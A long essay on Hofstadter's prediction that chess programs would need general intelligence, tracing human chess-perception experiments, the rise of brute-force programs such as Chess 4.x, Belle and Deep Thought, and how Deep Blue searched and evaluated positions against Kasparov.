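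Search is useless in the MU puzzle because there is no solution to find, and a searcher who never steps back will never learn this. Chess rarely presents that problem. A program that looks a few plies ahead and reasons backwards by minimax always arrives at some move, and looking further ahead usually produces a better one. It can do this without considering what chess is or whether the game is worth playing. The closest chess comes to the MU puzzle is a completely blocked position, where a person sees at once that neither side can make progress while a program goes on shuffling its pieces. An overview is useful there, but the premise requires it to be indispensable, and the shuffling usually does no harm.

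After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, judged in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction. The machine could already beat almost anyone, but it could not learn or think abstractly. It could not even have said whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one (it won't, because bishops move diagonally). Strictly speaking, Davis's judgment was a year early, since Kasparov, the best player in the world, had just beaten the machine.

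Davis also thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. He believed Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, seeing where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome this advantage within a chess match, but argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but it links intelligence to the ability to step outside a game, not to winning at chess, as Hofstadter's prediction required and Davis no longer claimed.

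It might also be possible to confine a program with an overview to chess. A grandmaster can think about poetry during a game but mostly doesn't. Being able to leave a task is different from wanting to, and boredom requires wants of some kind. Hofstadter gave a partial reply in another of the ten speculations, where he says that nobody will program emotions directly. He expected them to arise as by-products of the way a program is organized, as he thought they do in people. If so, a program organized enough like a person to have the overview might also have the moods. But this is a guess about what minds are like, and it doesn't bear on whether a chess champion needs a mind.

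### What a master sees in five seconds

Hofstadter based his view that the best chess takes real intelligence on experiments on how people perceive a chessboard, which he discusses in Chapter X.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked masters to think aloud, expected them to search differently from weaker players, but they mostly did not. According to Chase and Simon's summary in *Perception in Chess* (1973), masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But masters thought of the right moves early, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

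De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a recent grandmaster game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. Performance dropped sharply below master level.

William Chase and Herbert Simon, who had in 1957 forecast a computer champion, repeated the experiment at Carnegie-Mellon University with a beginner, a class A player (rated roughly 1800 to 1999 on the US scale) and a master. The master was Hans Berliner, who published his case against brute-force programs in the same year.

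Chase and Simon took their positions from published games between strong players. Half were middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, and half were endgames with 12 to 15. They also made eight random boards by taking real positions and scattering the pieces over the squares. In the memory test, a player looked at a position for five seconds, a partition then hid it, and the player rebuilt as much as possible on an empty board. If the result contained mistakes, the player cleared the board and got another five-second look. These are the average scores after the first look:

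| Positions | Master | Class A | Beginner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame, 12–15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Nine later positions from a puzzle book | 81% | 49% | 33% |

On the random boards, playing strength was unrelated to memory, and all three players placed fewer pieces correctly than the beginner had on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory than other people.

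Sixteen pieces is well short of the 23 or 24 de Groot's masters managed. Chase and Simon blamed their choice of positions. Some came from games between players below master strength, and some came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, where Berliner had complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position. They added nine positions from a book of puzzles based on master games, none of them in the middle of an exchange, and everyone's score went up. Berliner recognized four of the nine, but he scored nearly as well on the other five (79 percent) as on those four (83 percent), so he wasn't succeeding by remembering particular games.

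The experiment had only one player at each level, and each player saw only four random boards in the memory test, two from middle games and two from endgames. The small sample matters little for real positions, because the differences are large and agree with de Groot's, but a finding of no difference on random boards needs much more data. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, a later review of experiments with viewing times of 3 to 10 seconds, found that strong players generally keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. That fits Chase and Simon's explanation, because scattered pieces will form a few familiar groups by chance, and someone who knows more groups will spot more of them.

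Hofstadter simplifies this account in Chapter X. He credits all the experiments to de Groot's work in the 1940s, calls the random boards the clincher, and reports that masters were no better on them than novices. The random-board result came from later work by Chase and Simon and by two Dutch researchers, Jongman and Lemmens. Hofstadter's mistake is understandable, because Chase and Simon had themselves credited de Groot.

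### Chunks

Chase and Simon's explanation starts from the fact that masters, like everyone else, can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, about five in this case. If a master remembers 20 or more pieces after one look, each item must contain four or five of them. Such an item, called a chunk, is a familiar group of pieces that a player perceives and remembers as one unit, for example a castled king, the rook beside it and the three pawns in front. The player remembers a label for the group and uses it to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

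To find out where one chunk ends and the next begins, Chase and Simon videotaped the players copying a position that stayed in plain view. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces copied after the same glance were seldom placed more than two seconds apart. When a player looked back at the position before placing the next piece, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks. They applied the same rule to the memory test, which had no glances to mark the boundaries.

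This would be arbitrary if the pieces in a supposed chunk were unrelated, so they checked for five relations between each pair of pieces that a player put down one after the other: whether one attacked the other, whether one defended the other, whether the two stood on neighboring squares, whether they had the same color, and whether they were the same type. If players had placed the pieces in a random order, about 32 percent of the pairs would have had none of these relations. The figure was 3 percent for pairs placed after a single glance and 20 percent for pairs separated by a new glance.

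Closely related pairs, which share a color and type and sit on neighboring squares with one piece defending the other, are nearly always pawns in a chain. By chance they would make up less than 2 percent of all pairs. They made up 23 percent of the pairs within a glance and about 1 percent of those across glances. In the memory test, they made up 18 percent of the pairs with a short pause and under 3 percent of those with a long one. The same kinds of pieces go together in both tests, which is good evidence that chunks are real.

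All three players grouped pieces by much the same relations, so the beginner did not see the board in a wholly different way. A master differs from weaker players in the stock of patterns built up over years of practice, usually estimated at about 50,000 chunks.

Chase and Simon thought that this stock also explains how masters find good moves. Practice turns slow, deliberate reasoning into fast recognition, so a master can see a move that other players have to work out. In Chapter X, Hofstadter writes that bad moves hardly cross a master's mind, just as it never occurs to an amateur who knows the rules to move a rook diagonally. He calls this implicit pruning, to distinguish it from briefly considering a move and rejecting it.

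Chase and Simon's account was an answer to Dreyfus's question about how a player notices an undefended rook before calculating anything. "Zeroing in" could mean looking up patterns in a very large memory, which sounds like something a computer might do well.

### From people to programs

The experiments are good evidence about how people play chess, but they don't show how a machine has to play. Chunks help people get around a memory limit that computers don't have. A chess program stores the contents of all 64 squares exactly, so in de Groot's test it would rebuild real and random positions alike without a mistake. It would still need a way to choose a move, but it wouldn't have to choose as a master does. A machine that can examine millions of positions can choose well even if nearly all of them result from bad moves.

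If computers did need patterns to play well, strong chess would require something humanlike, but not necessarily general intelligence, because the patterns are only of chess pieces. Berliner's advantage disappeared when the same pieces were rearranged on the same board. Masters also remember a real position less well when they see it in mirror image, which suggests that each chunk is a particular arrangement in a particular place. Such knowledge is very narrow, so a program with 50,000 chess patterns in its memory could still be unable to discuss poetry.

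Hofstadter could reply that the stock of patterns matters less than the ability to form new ones. People acquire chess chunks with the same general ability to find structure that lets them read a page or make sense of a painting, both of which he mentions in Chapter X. This is a reasonable account of how a person becomes a master, but a program doesn't have to acquire its knowledge in the same way, because a programmer can put some of it in.

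Hofstadter strengthens the argument with some evidence that the other route, search, had been tried and had failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, he writes, people thought that the trick was to make a program look further ahead than any master can. Programs gradually reached that depth, but their play did not suddenly improve, and human experts could still soundly beat the best of them.

This is the only part of his evidence that concerns machines, and he overstated it. Programs did examine far more positions than masters, but by Berliner's account they usually searched about five plies ahead, while masters sometimes had to see 14 or more. If those figures are even roughly right, the programs of the 1970s had never searched deeper than a master in the lines that decide games. Their weak play showed that a wide, shallow search was not enough for master-level chess, but not whether a wide, deep search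 would be.

### What Hofstadter took from Hearst

Hofstadter seems to have based his prediction about chess programs on a friend's argument about how masters think. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, says in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that he got to know Eliot Hearst while writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hearst was a strong chess player and professor of psychology who had written about the differences between human experts and chess programs. He argued that the best players recognize a configuration as a certain kind of position that calls for a certain kind of strategy, and that programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognize abstract concepts. According to Mitchell, this persuaded Hofstadter.

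Her account draws on her interview with Hofstadter after a meeting in 2014, so it may rest on memories that were 35 years old. It fits the circumstances well, because Hearst had taught at Indiana University since 1970 and Hofstadter joined the computer science faculty there in 1977. Hearst's thesis also fills the gap in Hofstadter's reasoning between the recall experiments, which are about people, and Chapter XIX's claim about programs. If a program needs a general ability to recognize abstract concepts before it can beat the best players, Hofstadter had reason to expect it to have other interests.

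Hearst was an impressive authority to rely on. He won the New York State championship as a teenager, captained the US Olympic chess team in 1962 and held the titles of Senior Master and Life Master (Lawrence and Capshew, 2018, *Obituary*). In 1956 he beat Bobby Fischer, who was 13 and had played his "Game of the Century" three rounds earlier. Hearst had worked on the psychology of chess since at least 1967, when he wrote about it for *Psychology Today*, but most of his research was on learning in pigeons.

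All this made Hearst an expert on how masters play, but neither chess titles nor experimental psychology help much in judging what a fast computer could achieve without playing like a master. Simon knew the same experiments and had done some of them, and he had forecast a computer champion without suggesting that it would need to be good at anything else.

The state of the programs also made Hearst's thesis easy to believe. *Man and machine* (Hearst, 1977), a chapter on human and computer chess in a collection on chess skill, opens with two quotations. One is Simon's ten-year forecast. The other is from 1975, eight years after the forecast had run out, when the psychologist Earl Hunt described the chess programs of the day as trivial opponents for master players. Together they show that Simon was wrong about the date, which is weak evidence that what he predicted would never happen.

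Hearst was still known as a critic in October 1997, five months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. When Stanford University announced a symposium on computer chess and go that month, it introduced him as someone who had written critically about the subject. Another speaker, the computer scientist Monroe Newborn, held that programs like Deep Blue were thinking when they played.

### The other chess passage

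People who quote Hofstadter's prediction usually quote only Chapter XIX, but Chapter X contains a different forecast, directly after the discussion of de Groot. Hofstadter writes that programs that rely on brute-force look-ahead have not learned to think on a higher level, and that the hope of crushing all opposition by brute force has not worked out. But he adds that a look-ahead program with enough brute force may someday overcome the best human players. He thought this would be "a small intellectual gain" compared with the discovery that intelligence depends on the ability to create high-level descriptions of complicated things such as chessboards and paintings.

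On a plain reading, Hofstadter's statements in Chapters X and XIX conflict. In Chapter X he says that a program may come to exist that beats the best human players by brute-force look-ahead. Such a program would play only chess and could beat anyone at it, and in Chapter XIX he says that no program like that will exist.

Most readers would take "beat anyone" and "overcome the best human players" to mean the same thing. The two statements could be consistent if "beat anyone" meant something stricter, such as winning every time or beating future intelligent programs as well as people, but nothing in Chapter XIX suggests so strict a reading.

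Alternatively, Hofstadter may have been thinking in Chapter XIX only of programs that play by understanding the game. His explanation does begin with "real intelligence", and the chapter is about the future of artificial intelligence, a label he might have withheld from a machine that only searched. On this reading Deep Blue does not refute the prediction, but the prediction is then little more than the claim that a program with real intelligence will have real intelligence. Hofstadter also asked whether there would be chess programs that can beat anyone, without restricting how they work.

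The simpler reading is that Hofstadter thought a brute-force champion was possible but unlikely. "Perhaps someday" is compatible with a best guess of no, especially when the guess appears under the heading of speculations. In Chapter V, he notes that people used to say a computer would be world champion in ten years, and that after ten years had passed, the day still seemed more than ten years away. He offers this as evidence for Hofstadter's Law, which states that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's Law into account. The joke is about delay, which suggests he didn't consider a computer champion impossible.

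This reading makes the two forecasts consistent, but it doesn't strengthen the argument in Chapter XIX. There Hofstadter treats the link between unbeatable chess and general intelligence as more than probable. He says that real intelligence "inevitably" depends on an overview, and that nobody can contain a program that has one. But if enough brute force might produce unbeatable chess without real intelligence, as he concedes in Chapter X, these claims give no reason to expect an unbeatable chess program to be anything more than a chess program. His "no" then rests on his estimate of how far search could go, which he based on the weak programs of the 1970s and on Hearst.

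Hofstadter later treated Chapter XIX as his real forecast, and in 2014 he said he had been "dead wrong". The evidence he had supports the passage in Chapter X much better. The recall experiments show that masters depend on high-level descriptions of the board, but they don't rule out a machine that wins without such descriptions. Hofstadter put a low value on such a victory in print 18 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so he was not trying to explain away a defeat.

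## How did programs reach master level by search?

Hofstadter wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that human experts could soundly beat the best chess programs, but this was already out of date. According to Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, a program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open in February 1977 against players who included experts, the class just below master (2000 to 2199 on the US scale). The program relied on brute-force search, as did a machine that earned a master's rating in 1983.

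### Giving up selective search

Mac Hack, the program that beat Dreyfus in 1967, played at the level of an ordinary club player, far better than any earlier program. ChessBase quotes Richard Greenblatt as recalling that it entered about half a dozen human tournaments, where its best results were a win against a player rated 1720 and a draw with one rated 1880. Its best performance rating in a single tournament was 1820, and he believed its official rating was 1523.

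In 1970 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held a tournament for chess programs in New York. Greenblatt stayed away because he thought it healthier for programmers to enter their programs in local human tournaments whenever they were ready. Six programs took part, including one by Hans Berliner, and Northwestern's Chess 3.0 won all three of its games. Its main authors were Larry Atkin, who had started a chess program as an undergraduate, and David Slate, a physics student with a chess rating of 2050. By 1975 they had won the American computer championship five times in six years (Slate and Atkin 1988, *Chess 4.5*).

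The early versions of the program Chess used selective search. In 1973 Slate and Atkin wrote a new version, Chess 4.0, which used full-width search, also called brute force. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them as explaining that a suggestion from Peter Frey, a professor at Northwestern, set them thinking, and that they then "dumped selective searching" for an ostensibly more primitive method.

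Shannon had foreseen that a selective program would sometimes discard a strong move that looks like a blunder, such as a queen sacrifice. The filter has to judge each move before the program has looked at what it leads to, and it has to be right at every step of a line, for both players. Suppose it keeps the critical move in 99 positions out of 100, which would be very good. A line of five plies then survives intact about 95 percent of the time. If one such line matters at each of 40 turns, the filter will lose at least one of them in about 87 percent of games. (The 99 percent is invented, and many turns in a real game have no critical line, but the errors do add up in this way.)

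A full-width program can't make this mistake within the depth of its search. But it spends most of its time on absurd moves, so it can't look as far ahead and makes other mistakes as a result. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how quickly the program can search.

### Making every move affordable

Three techniques, together with alpha-beta pruning, brought the cost down.

**Iterative deepening** means searching the whole tree to one ply, then starting again and searching to two, then three, and so on until time runs out. The program uses the results of each search to choose which moves to try first in the next, which makes alpha-beta pruning much more effective. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5 under good pruning, so all the shallower searches together add only about 22 percent to the work of the last one.

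**Stored positions** save the program from doing the same work twice. If White makes two unrelated moves and Black makes two unrelated replies, the players can reach the same position in four different orders. The program keeps each position's score in a large table, usually called a transposition table, and looks it up when the position recurs.

**Quiescence search** continues past the fixed depth, but considers only captures and perhaps some checks, until the position is settled enough to score. This stops a program from counting a queen as won when the opponent is about to recapture.

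Monroe Newborn, who helped organize the 1970 tournament, credited iterative deepening with lifting programs from weak class A (rated 1800 or a little above) to nearly master level in a year or two. This probably gives one idea too much credit, since computers were also getting faster. Frey describes something close to a natural experiment on the effect of hardware. In July 1976, the version of Chess 4.5 that had played in the 1975 computer championship entered a human tournament in California, running on a more powerful machine. Slate and Atkin, who wrote the program, thought it was about class C (1400 to 1599). It won all five games against opponents rated 1693 to 1784, one of whom called it the "strongest 1572 player" he had ever seen. The more powerful machine may not explain the whole result, because Slate and Atkin may have underrated the program. Wall (2020) records in *CHESS x.x Chess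 Program* that Chess 4.0 had already scored 4.5 out of 6 in a tournament with 50 people in January 1974, a performance rating of 1736.

The main rival in these years was Kaissa, a Soviet program that won the first world computer championship in Stockholm in 1974, ahead of Chess 4.0. *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984) put both programs' ratings just above 1600 at the time. Kaissa's moves came by telephone from Moscow, and some competitors worried that a grandmaster might be in the room there. David Levy, the tournament director, arranged for an employee of the computer's British manufacturer to sit in the room and watch. At the next championship, in Toronto in 1977, Kaissa lost in the first round to Duchess, a program from Duke University, and then lost a demonstration game to Chess 4.6.

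The Northwestern program did especially well at fast chess. People overlook tactics when they have to hurry, while a program that searches every move loses only a ply or two of depth. In September 1977 it beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, who was rated 2485. Stean had five minutes for all his moves, and the program averaged seven seconds a move. During the game he called it a genius. The next May it beat Walter Browne, the US champion, though Browne was playing 43 other games at the same time.

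### Levy's bet

The best-known test of these programs started with a bet at a party. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls a workshop that Donald Michie ran in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary of £895. McCarthy called across the room to Michie, who asked to take half the bet.

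Seymour Papert later joined the bet with £250. Papert would have preferred to bet on five years, but Levy said this would be unfair to him. The programmer Ed Kozdrowicki also added £250. Around 1974 Michie added another £250, which brought the total to £1,250. He made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop.

Levy's first serious opponent was Chess 4.5, which he beat in a game at Carnegie-Mellon University in April 1977. He played the deciding match against Chess 4.7 in Toronto at the end of the ten years. The program could find any short tactical trick, so he checked carefully for those and otherwise made moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for its search to reach. The program would then play aimlessly, moving a piece away from a square it would need to defend much later.

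He overdid this in the first game and was lucky to draw, then won the next two. With the match going well, he experimented with sharp, tactical play from an unsound opening in the fourth game and lost. He returned to his method and won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3.5 to 1.5 without a sixth game.

Chess 4.7's strength is hard to estimate. Levy's score of 70 percent corresponds to a difference of about 150 rating points, but the match had only five games, and he deliberately played one of them in an open style. In an interview, he estimated his own rating at about 2510 on the US scale and the program's as at least 200 points lower, but he also agreed to a figure of roughly 2000 for the program. In 1984 he had written 1850. Levy exploited the weakness that Dreyfus and Berliner had described, the lack of a long-range plan, but the program was still a strong player.

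According to Levy, McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his check. McCarthy wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him. He was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute-force programs, which he did not consider intelligent. Levy was recalling the letter 27 years later, so the wording may not be exact. But it suggests that even before any program played at master level, a leading figure in the field had refused to call brute-force chess intelligent.

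In 1979 Levy made a new bet of $1,000 that he could stay ahead of the programs for another five years, and he won it by beating Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, 4–0. But in November 1984 he wrote that programs would eventually compete with world champions, and predicted that one would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within ten years. He also offered $1,000, to which the magazine *Omni* added $4,000, to the first team whose program could beat him in a match.

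### A master's rating

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, did not want to wait for faster supercomputers, so he and Joe Condon, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, built Belle, a machine whose circuits only generated and scored chess positions. In December 1978, an early version that examined about 5,000 positions a second beat Chess 4.7, which examined about 3,600. By 1980 Belle examined 160,000 a second and had cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. It searched eight or nine plies ahead.

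Belle won the 1980 world computer championship after a playoff against Chaos, one of the last strong programs to use selective search. In *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, and added that artificial intelligence researchers still did not readily accept the idea. But a playoff between two programs is weak evidence, because they differ in many other ways. In *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010), Lipton and Regan recalled a visit to Bell Laboratories during which Thompson explained his success more modestly, saying he thought his program probably had fewer bugs than its rivals.

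In September 1983 Belle became the first machine to earn the US master title, with a rating of 2203. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives the rating as 2250. A contributor to *Question about Program called Belle*, an online discussion among chess programmers, recalls that a program had to play 24 rated tournament games to qualify for the title.

Belle's master-level play refutes the claim that such play requires general intelligence, since its special circuits were useless for anything but chess. It also counts heavily against Good's belief that a good program would need essentially human methods, unless "good" meant well above master level. Berliner had estimated in 1973 that a master must look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. Belle's full-width search stopped well short of that, although its quiescence search followed captures further. Perhaps a player who never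 overlooks anything within eight plies can miss the occasional deep combination and still play at master level.

A rating of 2203 shows master-level results, but not master-level understanding. Levy prepared for Cray Blitz and exploited that gap to win 4–0, although the program had beaten players rated over 2300 in tournaments. But the prediction concerned the level of play, and results against ordinary tournament players are the usual measure of that. These results did not refute Hofstadter's own prediction, which was about a program that could beat anyone.

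### What is an extra ply worth?

Thompson also used Belle to measure how much searching deeper improved play. He matched versions of the machine that differed only in the number of plies they searched, so only depth could explain a consistent difference in results.

In his first experiment, published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply one, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply one. The formula 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the winner's share of the points, converts a score into a rating difference. The first result gives about 240 rating points and the second about 170. Over all 100 games, the average gain was 246 rating points per ply, with no sign that it shrank as the search went deeper.

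In the second experiment, which Condon and Thompson published in 1983, the versions that searched four to nine plies all played each other, for a total of 300 games. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points, with a slight hint of smaller gains from six plies onward.

Heinz (2000) points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that these matches were too short to settle the matter. By his method of calculating the margin of error, the five-ply version's score of 14.5 out of 20 is compatible with a true advantage of about 20 to 430 rating points. Heinz repeated the experiment with a commercial program, Fritz 6, over 14,650 games. The seven-ply version was 169 points stronger than the six-ply version, but the twelve-ply version was only 84 points stronger than the eleven-ply one. The deeper version lost about 11 percent of its games at every depth, but it won fewer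 and drew more as depth increased. The decline in its advantage is too large to be chance, though Fritz's plies are not quite the same as Belle's because Fritz shortened some lines and extended others.

These figures can be used to estimate how much faster hardware could raise a program's rating. With 30 legal moves in each position and perfect pruning, each additional ply multiplies the work by the square root of 30, about 5.5. *A short history of computer chess* puts the factor at five in practice. A tenfold increase in speed therefore adds log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4, plies. Without pruning, it would add only 0.7. Those 1.4 plies would add some 300 to 345 rating points at Thompson's rates, and about 120 at the rate Heinz found between eleven and twelve plies.

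Matches between versions of one program may exaggerate how much deeper search helps against people. Belle in 1980 was 44 times as fast as Chess 4.7, which should have added about 2.3 plies and 500 rating points. Its rating in 1983 was only about 350 points above Levy's lowest estimate for Chess 4.7. Part of the shortfall is that Belle gained less depth than expected, since the supercomputer programs already reached seven plies. Another part may be that a program searching one ply deeper finds everything the other version finds and a little more, an advantage it doesn't have over a person who plays differently.

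Even so, the practical lesson was encouraging for builders of faster machines. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation that a program would compete for the world title if it searched about 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched eight, and each additional ply required five times the speed, so the program would need a machine 625 to 3,125 times as fast, searching 100 million to 500 million positions a second. Deep Blue's speed in 1997 was within this range.

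### Little argument in 1983

Belle's rating seems to have caused hardly any public argument about intelligence. Thompson and Condon received a $5,000 prize from a fund that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had set up for advances in computer chess, and the US Chess Federation recognized the machine as a master. A likely reason is that no famous player had lost to it. A player reaches a rating of 2200 over many games against little-known opponents, and most newspaper readers would not have known what the number meant.

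Levy's 1984 magazine column is one of the few pieces that connected the milestone with intelligence. He argued that nobody doubts chess masters are intelligent, so a program that outplays people at an activity requiring intelligence must itself be intelligent. People use intelligence to play good chess, but Belle had cast doubt on whether a machine has to. Levy also applied his rule inconsistently. In the same column he wrote that Berliner's backgammon program, which had beaten the world champion in 1979, showed only limited intelligence because it took many of its decisions from a table. He judged that program by its method, as McCarthy had judged the chess programs.

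### Beyond master level

Berliner, who had argued in 1973 that a master program would need more knowledge, went on to lead the team behind HiTech, a chess machine that Carnegie-Mellon introduced in 1985. It combined special search hardware with a good deal of chess knowledge. In an experiment like Thompson's, his team later had it play 1,056 games along with Lotech, a version with some of the knowledge removed. HiTech gained an average of 195 points per ply and Lotech 232. If the difference is real, an extra ply helps more when the program has less knowledge, which would mean that depth can partly replace knowledge. But each match had only 16 games, so the difference may well be due to chance.

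A group of graduate students at the same university built Deep Thought, which examined about 750,000 positions a second, almost five times as many as Belle. In 1988 it beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles in a California tournament. Levy's forecast of a tournament win against a grandmaster came true with about six years to spare. The students won $10,000 from Fredkin's fund. Time described the award as the prize for the first computer with a grandmaster rating, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki it was for international master status, one step lower. *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, gives a rating of over 2550 for the machine's successor, Deep Thought II.

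Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match in October 1989. That December, Deep Thought played Levy in London for the *Omni* prize. Levy had trained with another international master and expected to lose 4–0, which he did. In the first game he reached a very good position, as he often had against earlier programs, but he still lost. "The program could just see too much," Levy said.

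## How did Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and how much did it know about chess?

In late 1989 IBM hired several of the students behind Deep Thought. One of them, Murray Campbell, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that the company wanted to know whether the best human players had something that computers would not match for the foreseeable future. Campbell worked on the new machine's chess knowledge, Joseph Hoane on its software and Feng-hsiung Hsu on its chips. Deep Blue played two six-game matches against Kasparov. It lost the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. An improved version won the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3.5–2.5.

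Both matches used normal tournament time limits, about three minutes a move, which made Kasparov much harder to beat than he would have been in fast chess. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a program on a personal computer in fast games but beat the same program 1.5–0.5 at tournament speed.

### One move through the machine

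The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Each chip was a complete chess machine that could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At full efficiency, the chips together would have searched about a billion positions a second, but the system sustained about 200 million because the processors could not keep every chip busy.

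In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue had White and played its first 17 moves without searching. The first nine came from its opening book, which grandmasters had helped the team to compile and which listed a recommended move for each of about 4,000 positions. The next eight came from the "extended book", a statistical summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. For every position in the first 30 or so moves of those games, the summary rated each move by how often grandmasters had played it, how strong they were, how recently they had played it and how well they had done. Deep Blue could play a very highly rated move at once. Otherwise it searched, and the rating gave the move a bonus of up to half a pawn. Moves 18 and 19 received small bonuses, 0.17 and 0.09 of a pawn. Kasparov then played a move that was not in the stored games, so the extended book could no longer help.

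By move 37 Deep Blue had a clear advantage and two promising options. It could move its queen to b6, deep in Black's position, which seemed to win material. Or it could play the quiet bishop move 37.Be4, which placed the bishop firmly in the center.

In Hsu's account of a typical twelve-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies in software, producing about a thousand positions. (Four plies with 30 moves at each would give 810,000, but good alpha-beta pruning leaves roughly the square root of that.) All 30 processors then shared these positions and searched four plies further, multiplying the number by another thousand. The chips searched the last four plies and also did the quiescence search of captures and some checks.

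At the end of each line of moves, the chip scored the position, starting with a fast evaluation that took one clock cycle and covered the largest items, such as material and the placing of the pieces. If the result was far too good or too bad to matter, the chip stopped there. This happened often, because a search that tries every move tries mostly terrible ones. Hsu reports that in a twelve-ply search, 60 to 90 percent of positions are off balance by more than a pawn. Only about 15 percent needed the slow evaluation, which took another 11 cycles and scanned the board one column at a time for features such as pinned pieces, weak pawns, trapped pieces and an exposed king.

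King safety is an example of how detailed the chip's evaluation was. Before the king had castled, the chip calculated three scores, one each for castling kingside, castling queenside and staying in the center. Each score took account of the attacking pieces, the pawns sheltering the king and the control of the squares around it. The chip then took a weighted average of the scores, with weights that depended on how easy it was to castle and which of the three places was safest. With made-up scores of 40, 10 and −30 hundredths of a pawn and weights of 70, 10 and 20 percent, king safety would contribute 28 + 1 − 6, or 23 hundredths of a pawn.

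The software searched some lines much deeper than twelve plies, and reached about 40 during the 1997 match. It extended any line that it classed as forcing, for example because one side had only one good reply. Following such lines takes little computation because there are few alternatives to examine. It also reduces the horizon effect, because the sacrifices that delay a loss beyond the search depth are usually forcing moves.

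Deep Blue used iterative deepening, so it reached a provisional decision at each depth. Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, reproduces the machine's log for move 37:

| Depth of search | Queen to b6 | Bishop to e4 | Seconds used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | +0.53 | | 9 |
| 10 | +0.55 | | 33 |
| 11 | +0.32 | +0.37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | | +0.37 | 199 |

The scores are in pawns. For the first half minute, Deep Blue ranked the queen move first. At depth 11 that move's score dropped, so the program looked for a replacement and scored the bishop move a twentieth of a pawn higher. Then the time ran out and Deep Blue played the bishop move.

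### How far do 36 billion positions go?

A machine that searches 200 million positions a second can search 36 billion in three minutes. If each position has 30 legal moves, minimax without pruning could search about seven plies in that time, since 30<sup>7</sup> is about 22 billion and 30<sup>8</sup> is 656 billion. With ideal pruning, a 14-ply search needs 2 × 30<sup>7</sup> − 1 positions, or about 44 billion, so 36 billion is nearly enough.

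Campbell, Hoane and Hsu reported in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue* that a three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 plies, not counting extensions. Without pruning, the same machine would have needed about 84 years to search twelve plies.

Searching twelve plies with ideal pruning requires only 1.5 billion positions, and Deep Blue could search about 25 times that many. Some of the surplus went into quiescence search, which by Hsu's estimate multiplies the number of positions by two to four. Extensions and imperfect move ordering have to account for the remaining factor of 6 to 12. These factors were probably smaller in practice, because the team's paper gives the average speed during the match as 126 million positions a second. Either way, Deep Blue gave up a ply or two of uniform depth, partly in exchange for looking much further along a few lines.

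### Philadelphia, 1996

Kasparov lost the opening game of the first match. No reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions before. Near the end he was trying to checkmate Deep Blue, in a position that would have frightened a human opponent. Chung-Jen Tan, the project's manager, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the machine had seen every move and was one step ahead.

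Kasparov then adapted. The score was level after four games, but he won the last two easily. He had offered a draw at move 23 of the fifth game, and the Deep Blue team received some criticism for refusing it.

Hsu drew the lesson that speed was not enough. Deep Thought had been a grandmaster in tournaments, where it met each opponent once, but a well-prepared opponent in a match could find a gap in a machine's knowledge and aim for it again and again. In a talk about the chips, Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, said that grandmasters "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". (A footnote to the title concedes that he did know close to nothing.)

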